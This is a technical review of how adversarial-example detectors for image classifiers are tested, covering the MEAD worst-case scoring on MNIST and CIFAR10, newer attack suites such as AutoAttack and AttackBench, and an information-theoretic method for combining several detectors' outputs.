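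The budgets listed for HopSkipJump and CW are also suspicious. On MNIST, HopSkipJump with a listed L2 budget of 0.1 fooled the classifier on 99% of digits, while PGD with five times that budget fooled it on at most 2%. The 0.1 is probably some other setting of the attack, not a limit on the size of the change. If so, these arms aren't comparable with PGD arms that have similar listed budgets.

### Duplicates, visible noise and missing attacks

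Of the 134 arms in the list, 128 use PGD, BIM or FGSM, and all of these follow the gradient of one of four losses, three of which overlap. Averaging a detector's results over such a list therefore mostly measures how it does against one kind of attack. If missing any one attack counts as a failure, duplicates distort the score less, but they still take time to run.

One way to find duplicate arms is to compare which images each one gets past the detector. If a second arm succeeds only on images where the first also succeeds, it adds nothing for that detector. Granese and colleagues noticed something like this with MagNet on CIFAR10. When MagNet caught the copy made with the most evasive loss, usually FR, it seemed to catch the other copies too. But the same arm could still be useful against another detector. A tester with time for only four L∞ arms would probably learn more from PGD with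 ACE, PGD with Gini, CW and Square Attack than from PGD with all four losses.

Budgets can also be too large. An L∞ budget of 0.125 lets every colour value move by about 32 of its 255 levels, which is often easy to see. Of the 74 L∞ arms, 50 have budgets at least this large. Granese and colleagues found that detectors generally recognise large changes more easily than small ones, so a detector's average over a list with many large budgets can overstate how well it recognises subtle attacks.

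Visible noise can be realistic, since nobody may be looking at the images that an automatic filter checks. But the altered image must still be useful to the attacker. Someone who uploads a banned picture wants other people to see it, and gains nothing if the noise has turned it grey. A simple precaution is to show people a sample of altered images at each budget and drop the budgets where they can no longer name what is in the picture.

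The most obvious gap in the list is that none of the 134 arms uses the L0 norm, which counts how many values have changed, regardless of how much. An L0 attacker might change a few pixels drastically and leave the rest alone, and a detector that looks for faint noise across the whole image could easily miss this. The list also has no black-box attack in L1, and only one arm that isn't limited by a norm.

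Square Attack, the arm that defeated NSS on CIFAR10, appears just once for each dataset, in L∞ at a budget of 0.125. The 2022 results therefore can't show how NSS would do against it at the other five budgets.

### Attack suites from 2025 and 2026

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, the suite for testing robust classifiers, in 2020. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, it became popular because it has fixed settings, checks automatically whether its attacks have converged and includes several kinds of attack:

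- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class, with a loss based on differences between the classifier's raw scores.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack.

AutoAttack's four attacks include a search for the smallest change, a black-box method and a type of loss that Granese and colleagues didn't pair with PGD. Their list is longer, but most of its entries are PGD, BIM and FGSM repeated at different budgets.

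More recent work has examined whether the attacks do what they are named for. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 attacks on nine networks using CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The benchmark gives every attack the same number of queries (passes forwards or backwards through the network). It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result any attack achieved, with 100% as the maximum.

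The same attack can score very differently depending on who wrote the code. On CIFAR10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions. A list of attack names and budgets therefore isn't enough to reproduce the result of a multi-armed test. A tester should also record the library, its version and all the settings, and run each attack on an undefended classifier to check that it works.

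AttackBench ranks attacks one at a time, which isn't the best way to assemble a set. Suppose three attacks look for the smallest change that fools a classifier on each of four images, and find these sizes:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.75 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

P and R are the two best attacks individually, but together they do no better than P alone. P and S together find a change of size 1 for every image, even though S is the weakest of the three on its own.

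In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) start with an empty set of attacks and a fixed total number of queries. At each step, they either add an attack or give more queries to one already in the set, whichever moves the set's results furthest toward those of the whole pool per extra query. Some attacks end up with only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because running them longer rarely finds a smaller change to the input.

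They built separate sets for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ and tested them on 13 defended classifiers that they had not used to choose the attacks. In L2, a set limited to 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In L1, the sets did at least as well on 8 classifiers with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. In L∞, the sets did so on at most 10, and AutoAttack did better on the rest. These scores compare each set with the best attacks in the pool, and an attack outside the pool could be stronger than all of them.

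Scionis and colleagues also argue against testing at a single budget. Their attacks find the smallest successful change for each image, so one run measures accuracy at every budget. When they changed the L2 budget used to rank CIFAR10 classifiers with AutoAttack, 17 moved by at least five places. Granese and colleagues had already avoided this problem by testing detectors at six or seven budgets under each norm.

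The newer suites can fill the L0 gap and help a tester avoid weak code, but they measure classifiers, and their attacks may not be enough to test a detector. An attack that looks for the smallest change tends to stop just past the boundary between classes, close to where attacks using the Gini objective end up. A detector must also handle inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so the tester still needs attacks that use their full budget to maximise ACE.

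The same method of choosing attacks could work here if the goal becomes getting images past detectors rather than finding smaller changes. At each step, the tester would add the arm that gets the most new images past a few trial detectors per extra query, stopping when further arms get almost no new images through. The trial detectors should not include the detector under test, because the attacker in this setting doesn't know that detector.

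## Scoring a detector by the attack it misses

In 2022, Granese and colleagues used worst-case scoring, in which a detector gets credit for an image attacked by several arms only if it flags every altered copy that fooled the classifier. This is stricter than treating the copies as separate inputs and averaging the detector's results over them.

### The procedure step by step

Granese and colleagues call their procedure MEAD. For each group of arms with the same norm and budget, the tester does the following:

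1. Apply every arm in the group to each test image.
2. Discard the copies that the classifier still labels correctly.
3. Run the detector on the clean images and the remaining copies, and set a threshold for the alarm.
4. Count an attacked image as a true positive if the detector flags all of its remaining copies, and as a false negative if it misses even one.
5. Count a clean image as a false positive if the detector flags it, and as a true negative otherwise.
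6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at every threshold, then calculate AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR from the counts.

In the made-up example below, the attacker runs PGD with each of the four losses on four images, and the detector's threshold is 0.5. A dash marks a copy that failed to fool the classifier.

| Image | ACE | KL | Gini | FR | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | True positive |
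| 2 | 0.90 | – | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | False negative |
| 3 | 0.70 | – | 0.80 | – | 0.70 | True positive |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – | Left out |

The detector flags eight of the nine successful copies, or 89%, but gets credit for only two of the three attacked images, or 67%.

A detector flags every copy of an image exactly when the lowest score among them is above the threshold. The tester can therefore keep only the lowest score for each image and calculate AUROC in the usual way. If four clean images score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55, the attacked images score higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so AUROC is 83%. Treating the nine copies as separate inputs would give 34 out of 36, or 94%.

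Image 4 has no successful copies for the detector to miss, so a carelessly written program might count it as a true positive at every threshold. Granese and colleagues can't have done this. On MNIST with an L2 budget of 0.125, their PGD arms produced an average of 0.04 successful copies per digit, so at least 96% of the digits had none. Counting all of those as true positives would have given every detector an AUROC of at least 96%, but KD-BU's was 43.0%.

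The written procedure and its formula treat Image 3 differently. Granese and colleagues define a true positive as an image for which, for every loss ℓ, f(a_ℓ(x)) ≠ y and d(a_ℓ(x), γ) = 1. Here a_ℓ(x) is the altered copy, f is the classifier, y is the true label and d is the detector's verdict at threshold γ. Every copy must therefore both fool the classifier and set off the alarm. A false negative needs only one copy that fools the classifier without setting off the alarm. Image 3 is neither a true positive nor a false negative, so it is left out of the calculation, and the true positive rate falls from 67% to 50%.

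The formula is unfair to the detector, because an image can count as a true positive only if all the arms fool the classifier, but can count against the detector if just one does. On CIFAR10, PGD with the FR loss never fooled the classifier on more than 54% of images in L1 or L2, so under the formula almost half the images could never have been true positives. Granese and colleagues clearly meant the definition in the text, because they count a case as a true positive when the ACE copy fails to fool the classifier and the detector catches the other three. The code should require that at least one copy fools the classifier and that the detector flags every copy that does.

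### How the misses add up

A detector's worst-case score depends on whether it misses the same images under every arm, which arm-by-arm scores don't show. Suppose four arms always fool the classifier on a set of 100 images, and the detector catches 90 of the 100 copies from each arm. If it misses the same ten images every time, its worst-case score is 90%. If it misses ten different images for each arm, 40 images have a missed copy and the score is 60%. If the misses are independent, the expected score is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

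With 13 arms, the detector misses 130 copies in total. These could include at least one copy of each of the 100 images, so the score could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the score is 25%. In every case, an attacker who picks one arm at random for each image gets caught 90% of the time.

FPR at 95% TPR rises too. If a detector's misses are independent across arms, it has to catch 98.7% of the copies from each of four arms, or 99.6% from each of 13, to catch every copy of 95% of the images. The tester has to lower the threshold to reach those rates, so the detector flags more clean images, even if no single arm is hard to detect.

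### What a guessing detector would score

An AUROC of 50% normally means that a detector does no better than guessing. Under worst-case scoring, the chance level is lower. (The calculation that follows is not from Granese and colleagues.)

Suppose a detector gives every input an independent random score, and all m arms fool the classifier. The attacked image ranks above the clean image only if the lowest of its m scores is above the clean image's score, so the clean image's score must be the lowest of the m + 1 scores. Each score is equally likely to be the lowest, so the AUROC is 1/(m + 1).

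| Arms | AUROC from guessing | FPR at 95% TPR from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 98.7% |
| 13 | 7% | 99.6% |

In a real test, some arms fail on some images, which leaves fewer copies and raises the chance level. For PGD on CIFAR10 with an L1 budget of 40, an average of 2.8 of the four copies succeeded. Independent guessing would then give an AUROC between 25% and 32%, depending on how the successes were spread over the images.

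However, a useless detector's scores may not be independent. If it responds to the picture and ignores the noise, it will give all the copies of an image about the same score, and its AUROC will stay near 50% with any number of arms. So in a group of four, a detector that can't detect the attack will normally have an AUROC between 20% and 50%, and an AUROC of 40% is hard to interpret without the AUROCs for the individual arms.

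KD-BU was a weak detector on CIFAR10, but the scores below don't show that it was worse than guessing. Granese and colleagues write that it is worse than a random detector in most settings, apparently comparing it with 50%. Against groups of 12 or 13 L∞ arms, it scored between 29.2% and 45.1%, well above what independent guessing would give. Against one L1 arm at a time, where the chance level is 50%, it scored between 54.0% and 93.7%.

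NSS scored 9.4% against 13 arms, which happens to be close to what independent guessing would give. But NSS also scored 9.4% when the attacker used a single loss, which left four arms, including Square Attack. Independent guessing would give at least 20% against four arms, so NSS did worse than chance there.

### How five detectors did

Granese and colleagues used a small convolutional network as the classifier for MNIST and a ResNet-18, a common image network, for CIFAR10. The table gives each detector's AUROC in per cent, averaged over all the groups under each norm. The "one loss" columns give the range of the four averages when the attacker uses a single loss, and the "all" columns give the score when the detector has to catch the copies from all four losses.

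| Dataset | Detector | L1, one loss | L1, all | L2, one loss | L2, all | L∞, one loss | L∞, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | NSS | 67.1–67.8 | 62.9 | 65.1–68.7 | 64.0 | 73.7–77.2 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR10 | LID | 69.1–88.9 | 50.8 | 73.2–82.5 | 63.5 | 71.3–82.0 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR10 | KD-BU | 69.8–74.3 | 50.9 | 70.6–71.7 | 59.0 | 53.7–68.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR10 | Feature squeezing | 73.5–92.9 | 75.4 | 73.7–87.6 | 74.9 | 58.2–77.5 | 52.7 |
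| CIFAR10 | MagNet | 49.1–50.1 | 49.6 | 50.5–52.3 | 50.9 | 79.2–80.2 | 78.0 |
| MNIST | NSS | 97.0–97.4 | 96.8 | 90.6–91.4 | 90.3 | 89.5–90.0 | 88.7 |
| MNIST | LID | 83.7–90.4 | 79.9 | 86.1–87.6 | 85.6 | 83.0–88.7 | 77.9 |
| MNIST | KD-BU | 58.9–61.4 | 45.6 | 59.3–59.9 | 50.3 | 42.8–48.6 | 34.1 |
| MNIST | Feature squeezing | 83.2–83.5 | 79.8 | 74.5–75.6 | 73.5 | 79.0–80.8 | 76.4 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 98.1–98.3 | 98.1 | 89.7–90.8 | 90.0 | 98.4–98.5 | 98.5 |

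Granese and colleagues call the one-loss results "single-armed", but only the L1 results are. Each L∞ group still has three to five arms with the same loss, and the detector has to catch them all, so the comparison understates how much the extra arms lower its score. The L2 averages also understate the drop, because they include DeepFool, CW and HopSkipJump, each in a group of its own with identical scores in both columns. KD-BU's L2 average on CIFAR10 was 12.6 points lower against all four losses than against ACE alone, but the difference was 18.0 points across only the PGD groups.

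On CIFAR10 in L1, where one arm is compared with four, LID and KD-BU scored around 70% or better against any single loss but about 51% against all four. This suggests that each loss evaded them on different images. NSS's score fell by less than five points on average, so the losses must have evaded it on many of the same images.

MagNet barely changed, but its L1 score on CIFAR10 was already about 50% against a single arm. If it had scored the copies independently at random, adding three arms would have lowered that towards the 20s. It seems instead to have given all the copies of an image similar scores, as a detector would if it responded to the picture and not to the noise. A small drop under worst-case scoring therefore doesn't show that a detector is good.

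In L1, feature squeezing scored slightly higher against all four losses together (75.4%) than against Gini alone (73.5%) because failed copies were discarded. At a budget of 40, at least a quarter of the images had no Gini copy in the combined test. Feature squeezing easily catches the other kinds of copy at that budget, with an AUROC of 99.0% for each, so the images without a Gini copy raised its score.

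Some of the combined scores are lower than the written procedure seems to allow. For LID at the same budget, the success rates and single-loss scores imply a combined AUROC of at least 61%, even if no two arms got past the detector on the same image, but the reported figure is 54.9%. Feature squeezing's score is also about two points too low. The tests may have used different clean images, or the code may have followed the formula rather than the text. Either way, a difference of a few points between detectors in these results shouldn't count for much.

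### Which detectors held up best

The next table gives the overall averages from Granese and colleagues, in per cent, and adds each detector's lowest AUROC in any CIFAR10 group.

| Detector | Type | MNIST AUROC | MNIST FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR10 AUROC | CIFAR10 FPR at 95% TPR | Lowest CIFAR10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Supervised | 90.7 | 29.3 | 71.8 | 66.1 | 9.4 |
| LID | Supervised | 85.4 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 37.5 |
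| KD-BU | Supervised | 51.5 | 93.9 | 53.0 | 95.2 | 29.2 |
| Feature squeezing | Unsupervised | 72.8 | 71.3 | 66.4 | 73.6 | 46.5 |
| MagNet | Unsupervised | 93.4 | 29.8 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 43.1 |

MagNet scored best on MNIST, and NSS scored best on CIFAR10. In their current form, none of the five detectors would be much use on CIFAR10. Even NSS would flag about two-thirds of the clean images on average if its threshold were set to catch every copy of 95% of the attacked images.

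NSS's lead on CIFAR10 also depends on how the averages were weighted. Granese and colleagues gave equal weight to L1, L2, L∞ and the spatial attack, so the spatial attack makes up a quarter of the average, although it is only one of 134 arms and fooled the classifier on only 24% of the images. NSS had an AUROC of 88.5% against it, and feature squeezing had 62.7%. Without the spatial attack, feature squeezing would lead NSS by 67.7% to 66.3%.

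There is an inconsistency in averaging at all here. Within a group, one missed copy fails the whole image, but across groups a good result makes up for a bad one. A defender who applied the worst-case rule throughout would look at the last column, where NSS falls from first place to last. (The order of the other four is less certain, since their lowest scores come from groups of different sizes.)

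Averages over budgets also hide some details. On MNIST, four of the ten groups in the L2 average are based on very few digits, because PGD rarely succeeded at the smallest budgets. On CIFAR10, NSS generally did better as the noise grew, with its L2 score rising from 48.3% at the smallest budget to 82.6% at the largest. But in L∞ its AUROC fell from 97.3% at a budget of 0.25 to 82.5% at 0.5, and its FPR at 95% TPR went from 0.6% to 100%. To catch 95% of the attacked images at the larger budget, it had to flag every clean image. The copies it missed came from Gini and FR, while its AUROC against either ACE or KL was 99.7% at both budgets. On MNIST, LID got worse as the noise grew, from 88.1% at the smallest L1 budget to 74.5% at the largest.

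### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

Supervised detectors had no consistent advantage over unsupervised ones in this test, even though they learn from attacked images. On both datasets, the top two detectors were one supervised and one unsupervised, and KD-BU, which is supervised, came last. Granese and colleagues concluded that what a detector learns from one attack doesn't carry over well enough to others, with NSS as the exception.

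Five detectors are too few for a firm conclusion. All three supervised ones trained on a single attack, so the results don't show how they would do after training on several. But unfamiliar attacks can't easily explain all of the poor results. At the norm and budget used in training, and with the ACE loss, LID had an AUROC of 55.5% and KD-BU 52.8%. That group also included FGSM and BIM, but BIM is nearly the same attack as PGD. Unless the single-step FGSM copies caused most of the errors, these two detectors performed poorly even on attacks much like the ones they had trained on.

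Granese and colleagues also report that unsupervised detectors have trouble with attacks that use the Gini loss. They argue that Gini leaves images close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a detector can easily mistake them for clean ones. Feature squeezing's results on CIFAR10 fit this, with an average L1 score of 73.5% against Gini and about 93% against each of the other losses. But MagNet did no worse in L1 against Gini than against the other losses, and feature squeezing's L1 gap on MNIST was at most 0.3 points. The problem may therefore be specific to feature squeezing on CIFAR10.

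### When the worst case is too harsh

Worst-case scoring is appropriate when an attacker can send every copy and loses nothing if the detector refuses some, but it is too harsh on the detector when the attacker has only a few tries or would be noticed. Stateful detectors, for example, compare each new input with earlier ones to find the near-duplicates that an attacker's search produces. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), existing stateful detectors would probably flag a black-box attacker who repeatedly queried a model with similar inputs to learn how it behaves. Thirteen copies of a picture would give such a detector fewer inputs to compare than that kind of search would, and an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

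To allow for attackers who can't send every copy, a tester can report the score for different numbers of tries. Suppose a detector flags 12 of the 13 copies of an image, and the attacker sends copies in random order without repeating any. The chance that the detector flags every copy sent is 92% for one try, 69% for four and zero for all 13. In general, if the detector flags f of the m successful copies, the chance that it catches all of k tries is C(f, k)/C(m, k), where C(f, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from f. Averaged over all the images, this gives the random-arm score at k = 1 and the worst-case score at k = m. The tester doesn't need to run any more attacks to calculate these scores, because the detector has already been tested on every copy.

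Worst-case scores from different tests are also hard to compare. On the same set of images, adding an arm can lower a detector's score but never raise it, so an AUROC of 70% against four arms may well be less impressive than 60% against 13. The choice of arms could also be used to mislead, whether by a developer who leaves some out to make a detector look better or by a rival who adds more to make it look worse.

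The same problem affects the claim by Granese and colleagues that L∞ attacks, which they tested in larger groups, are the hardest to detect. Their CIFAR10 averages also support the claim only for KD-BU and feature squeezing. NSS and MagNet did better on L∞ attacks than on any others, despite the larger groups.

The overlap between misses matters as well as the number of arms, so correcting for the number alone would not be enough. The simplest remedy is to compare detectors only on the same images and arms. If testers also published the detector's score for every copy, others could recalculate the result for any subset of arms and see which arm caused a low score. The worst-case score alone can't distinguish a detector that misses one copy of each image from one that misses all 13, although the first needs improvement against one kind of attack and the second needs replacing.

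### Why an average isn't enough

The argument for worst-case scoring is that the attacker chooses which arm to use. An average over arms reflects one particular mix of attacks, and the attacker can use a different one.

*TraceGuard* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. The experiment mixed poisons from several attacks, always with 600 poisoned examples among 100,000, and measured how many of the poisoned examples a filter found. The filter found 70.2% of them in one mixture and 85.5% in another. The result was higher for the second mixture mainly because it contained less of the attack that the filter detected poorly. The filter was not much better at detecting any individual attack.

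The average is still the right figure for predicting how many attacks will get through next month from attackers who don't adapt, but it must be weighted by how common each attack is, which few defenders know. Judging whether a determined attacker can get through at all requires the worst case. A test report should give both figures, along with the score for each arm.

As of October 2026, the MEAD score does not seem to have been widely used outside the group that proposed it, or to have attracted published criticism. Granese and colleagues used it again in 2023 to test a combination of detectors, adding SVHN as a dataset. In 2024, they extended it to several simultaneous adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries to fool the detectors as well as the classifier.

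## Combining several detectors into one

None of the five detectors in the 2022 tests did well against every group of attacks, but they didn't all fail against the same ones. A defender who runs several detectors can therefore hope that at least one detects whichever arm the attacker uses. The defender then needs an aggregator, a rule that turns the detectors' outputs into a single probability of tampering.

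In 2023, Granese and colleagues derived an aggregator from information theory. Their 2024 version keeps the derivation but changes the algorithm that computes the answer. Both versions need soft detectors, which output a probability of tampering rather than a yes or no.

Suppose four detectors estimate the probability that an image is an attack as 0.99, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The image could be an attack that only one of them recognises, or a clean image that one of them has misjudged. The average is 0.32, so averaging the outputs with a threshold of 0.5 would let the image through. The aggregator gives about 0.575, which would raise an alarm.

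### The objective

Let p be one detector's probability that someone has tampered with the input, and q the combined probability that the defender has to choose. The cross-entropy between them is

CE(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The penalty for answering q is −log q if the input turns out to be attacked and −log(1 − q) if it turns out to be clean. Cross-entropy is the average penalty if p is the true chance of an attack. In the example, answering 0.32 costs 1.12 nats if the detector at 0.99 is right and 0.46 if the detectors at 0.10 are right.

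The defender doesn't know which arm is in use, and so doesn't know which detector to believe. Granese and colleagues therefore look for the q whose largest cross-entropy against any detector in the pool is as small as possible:

min over q of max over k of CE(pₖ, q),

where pₖ is the output of detector k. They solve this problem afresh for each input, and q may be any probability, whether or not one of the detectors produced it.

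### From cross-entropy to regret

Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

CE(p, q) = h(p) + D(p‖q).

The first part, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is the entropy of the detector's output, which measures how unsure the detector is. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.693, when p is 0.5. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also served as one of the four attack losses. With two outcomes it is

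D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the regret, the extra penalty for answering q when p was right. It is zero only if q equals p.

Granese and colleagues write that the original objective is computationally intractable, and they replace it with an upper bound. The largest of several sums can't exceed the largest first part plus the largest second part, so

max CE(pₖ, q) ≤ max h(pₖ) + max D(pₖ‖q).

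The entropies don't depend on q, so only the largest regret is left to minimise. The table compares four possible answers for the pool in the example, in nats.

| Combined answer q | Cross-entropy against 0.99 | Cross-entropy against 0.10 | Regret against 0.99 | Regret against 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (the average) | 1.12 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.575 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
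| 0.99 (the maximum) | 0.06 | 4.15 | 0 | 3.82 |

Of these, 0.50 has the smallest worst-case cross-entropy and 0.575 has the smallest worst-case regret. Minimising the bound therefore gives a different answer from minimising the original objective.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

The rest of the derivation turns "find the q with the smallest worst regret" into a problem with a standard solution.

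1. **Replace the worst detector with the worst weights.** Give each detector a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the regrets. This average can't exceed the largest regret, and it equals the largest regret when all the weight is on the detector that has it. Maximising over weights therefore gives the same number as maximising over detectors.
2. **Change the order.** The problem is now a game in which the defender picks q to lower the average regret and an opponent picks the weights to raise it. Moving second is usually an advantage, because the second player can respond to the first. But John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference in games of a certain shape. This game qualifies because the average regret is linear in the weights and convex (bowl-shaped) in q. The opponent can therefore go first.
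3. **Find the best q for fixed weights.** Let m be the weighted average of the outputs, Σ wₖpₖ. For any q, the average regret Σ wₖD(pₖ‖q) equals Σ wₖD(pₖ‖m) + D(m‖q). Only the last term involves q, and it is zero when q = m, so the defender's best answer is m.
4. **Find the opponent's best weights.** These are the weights that maximise what remains, Σ wₖD(pₖ‖m), which is the mutual information between the choice of detector and its verdict.

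The combined answer is thus a weighted average of the detectors' outputs:

q* = Σ wₖ*pₖ, where the weights w* maximise I(Ω; Z).

Here Ω is the choice of detector and Z is the verdict, attacked or clean. Suppose someone picks a detector at random according to the weights, then draws a verdict with the probability that this detector gives. The mutual information I(Ω; Z) is how much the verdict reveals, on average, about which detector was picked. It is zero if all the detectors agree, since the verdict then provides no information about the choice, or if one detector has all the weight, since the choice is then already known. It is largest when the weight is divided between detectors that disagree.

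In the example, the mutual information is 0.37 nats when all four detectors have equal weights. It reaches its maximum of 0.50 nats when the detector at 0.99 has about 53% of the weight and the other three share the rest. This maximum equals the smallest worst-case regret in the table, as the derivation requires.

These weights depend only on how the outputs for one image differ, so they don't measure how reliable a detector is. The same detector may get most of the weight for one image and none for the next.

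### Computing the weights

Communications engineers solve the same problem when they calculate the capacity of a noisy channel, the highest rate at which it can carry information. The symbol sent takes the place of the detector, and the symbol received takes the place of the verdict. In 2024, Granese and colleagues used a standard method for this, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. For K detectors it runs as follows:

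1. Start with equal weights, wₖ = 1/K.
2. For each verdict z (attacked or clean), calculate each detector's share of the weighted probability: φₖ(z) = wₖpₖ(z) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(z). Here pₖ(attacked) is pₖ and pₖ(clean) is 1 − pₖ.
3. Multiply together φₖ(z)^pₖ(z) for the two verdicts, and divide by the total over all detectors so that the results add up to 1. These are the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing, then return Σ wₖpₖ.

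Steps 2 and 3 simplify to multiplying each weight by e raised to that detector's current regret, then rescaling the weights. A detector whose output is far from the current combined answer gains weight, which pulls the answer towards that output.

For the outputs 0.99, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the first few rounds are:

| Round | Weight of the detector at 0.99 | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 0.32 |
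| 1 | 45.8% | 0.508 |
| 2 | 51.8% | 0.561 |
| 3 | 53.1% | 0.572 |
| 4 | 53.3% | 0.574 |
| Limit | 53.4% | 0.575 |

The algorithm starts from the plain average, and in this case a single round is enough to carry the answer past 0.5.

In 2023, Granese and colleagues used SciPy's general-purpose optimiser SLSQP, also starting from equal weights. They noted that its iteration limit and stopping tolerance might need tuning for individual inputs. SLSQP took 1 minute 35 seconds per attack, compared with 5 seconds for Blahut-Arimoto and 20 seconds for NSS. For the largest group of 13 arms, switching to Blahut-Arimoto cut the time from about 21 minutes to about 65 seconds. Detection scores hardly changed, as expected of two methods that solve the same problem. Mutual information is a concave function of the weights, so neither method can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

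### A formula for yes-or-no verdicts

A detector has only two possible verdicts, and in that case the problem doesn't need an iterative algorithm at all. (The calculations from here to the end of the next part are not from Granese and colleagues.)

For a fixed q, the regret is zero at p = q and rises as p moves away in either direction. The detector with the largest regret must therefore have either the lowest or the highest output in the pool. As q moves up from the lowest output to the highest, the regret against the lowest grows from zero and the regret against the highest shrinks to zero. The larger of the two is as small as possible where they are equal, which gives

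logit(q) = (h(low) − h(high)) / (high − low),

where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)).

In the example, h(0.10) is 0.325 and h(0.99) is 0.056. The difference, 0.269, divided by 0.89 gives a logit of 0.302, so q = 1/(1 + e^−0.302), or about 0.575. If the highest and lowest outputs are equal, a program should return that value to avoid dividing by zero.

Now suppose the outputs are 0.01, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The formula gives about 0.425, while the average is 0.68. At a threshold of 0.5, averaging would raise an alarm but the aggregator would not. One confident detector can therefore override the other three, either by raising an alarm or by suppressing one.

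The number of detectors on each side doesn't affect the combined score. The pool 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 also gets 0.575, although three of its four detectors strongly indicate an attack. This can be useful when a pool contains near-duplicates. In the 2024 pool, for example, three of the four detectors were trained on attacks with overlapping losses (ACE, KL and FR). An average could let those three outweigh the one trained on Gini, but the aggregator prevents this. However, it also gives no extra weight to real agreement between independent detectors.

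By a known result about channels with two inputs, q always lies between about 37% and 63% of the way from the lowest output to the highest (the exact limits are 1/e and 1 − 1/e), so it is never far from the midpoint. If the threshold is 0.5, q is above it exactly when the midpoint is. The formula gives a q above 0.5 when h(low) is greater than h(high), which happens when the highest output is further from 0.5 than the lowest. The defender could therefore skip the logarithms and raise an alarm whenever the lowest and highest outputs add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.09 in the first example and 0.91 in the second.

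### The objective that the papers set aside

The original objective also has a simple solution when there are two outcomes. At q = 0.5, the cross-entropy is log 2 whatever a detector outputs. If some outputs are below 0.5 and others above, the best answer is 0.5, because raising q increases the cross-entropy against the low outputs and lowering it increases the cross-entropy against the high ones. If all the outputs are above 0.5, the best answer is the lowest of them, and if all are below, it is the highest.

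The original objective is still tractable with more than two outcomes. Exchanging the minimum and maximum in the same way turns it into a search for the weighted average with the highest entropy, which is also a concave problem that standard software can solve.

A better reason to prefer regret is that the original objective produces too many ties for a detection system, which has to rank inputs from least to most suspicious. The pools (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) would both get 0.5, although the first strongly suggests an attack and the second a clean image. The regret version gives them 0.78 and 0.22.

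The ties arise because cross-entropy includes the detector's own uncertainty, which no choice of q can reduce. A broken detector that always gave 0.5 would force the combined answer to 0.5. Regret subtracts that uncertainty, so a confident output can still move the answer. With one detector at 0.5 and another at 0.99, the regret version gives 0.79.

### What "optimal" means

Granese and colleagues call their aggregator optimal because no other answer has a smaller worst-case regret relative to the pool. The regret compares its answer q only with the detectors' outputs, not with whether the input was actually attacked, so the optimal aggregator doesn't necessarily make the fewest detection errors. If all four detectors give an attacked image a 0.05 probability of being attacked, the aggregator also gives 0.05 and misses the attack with zero regret.

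The method assumes that for every arm the attacker might use, the pool contains an effective detector, which Granese and colleagues define as one that can accurately tell clean inputs from inputs altered by at least one of the attacker's strategies. If so, one of the detectors' outputs should be close to the truth. The defender doesn't know which one, but an answer with little regret against all of them also has little regret against that one.

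With two outcomes, answering 0.5 to everything never has a regret of more than log 2, so the best answer can't have more than that either. If the detector for the arm in use is certain of an attack (p = 1), the regret is −log q, so q must be at least 0.5. If it is certain that the image is clean, q can be at most 0.5. So q is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from a detector that is certain, but it can be exactly 0.5, as it is when the detectors output 1, 0, 0 and 0. Since Granese and colleagues raise the alarm only when q is above the threshold, a threshold of 0.5 would miss an attack that only the first detector caught.

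In 2023, Granese and colleagues acknowledged that the combination was sometimes slightly less accurate than the best detector in the pool, for example against a PGD attack with the FR loss and an L1 budget of 40. They pointed out that a single detector's decision depends only on which outcome has the higher probability, while the aggregator uses the full probabilities, which can differ greatly even between two correct detectors.

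Overconfidence is therefore a weakness. Suppose one detector outputs 0.10 and another outputs 0.90, giving a combined output of 0.50. If the second detector is badly calibrated and outputs 0.999 instead of 0.90, the combined output rises to 0.59. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a defender with no data cannot correct them.

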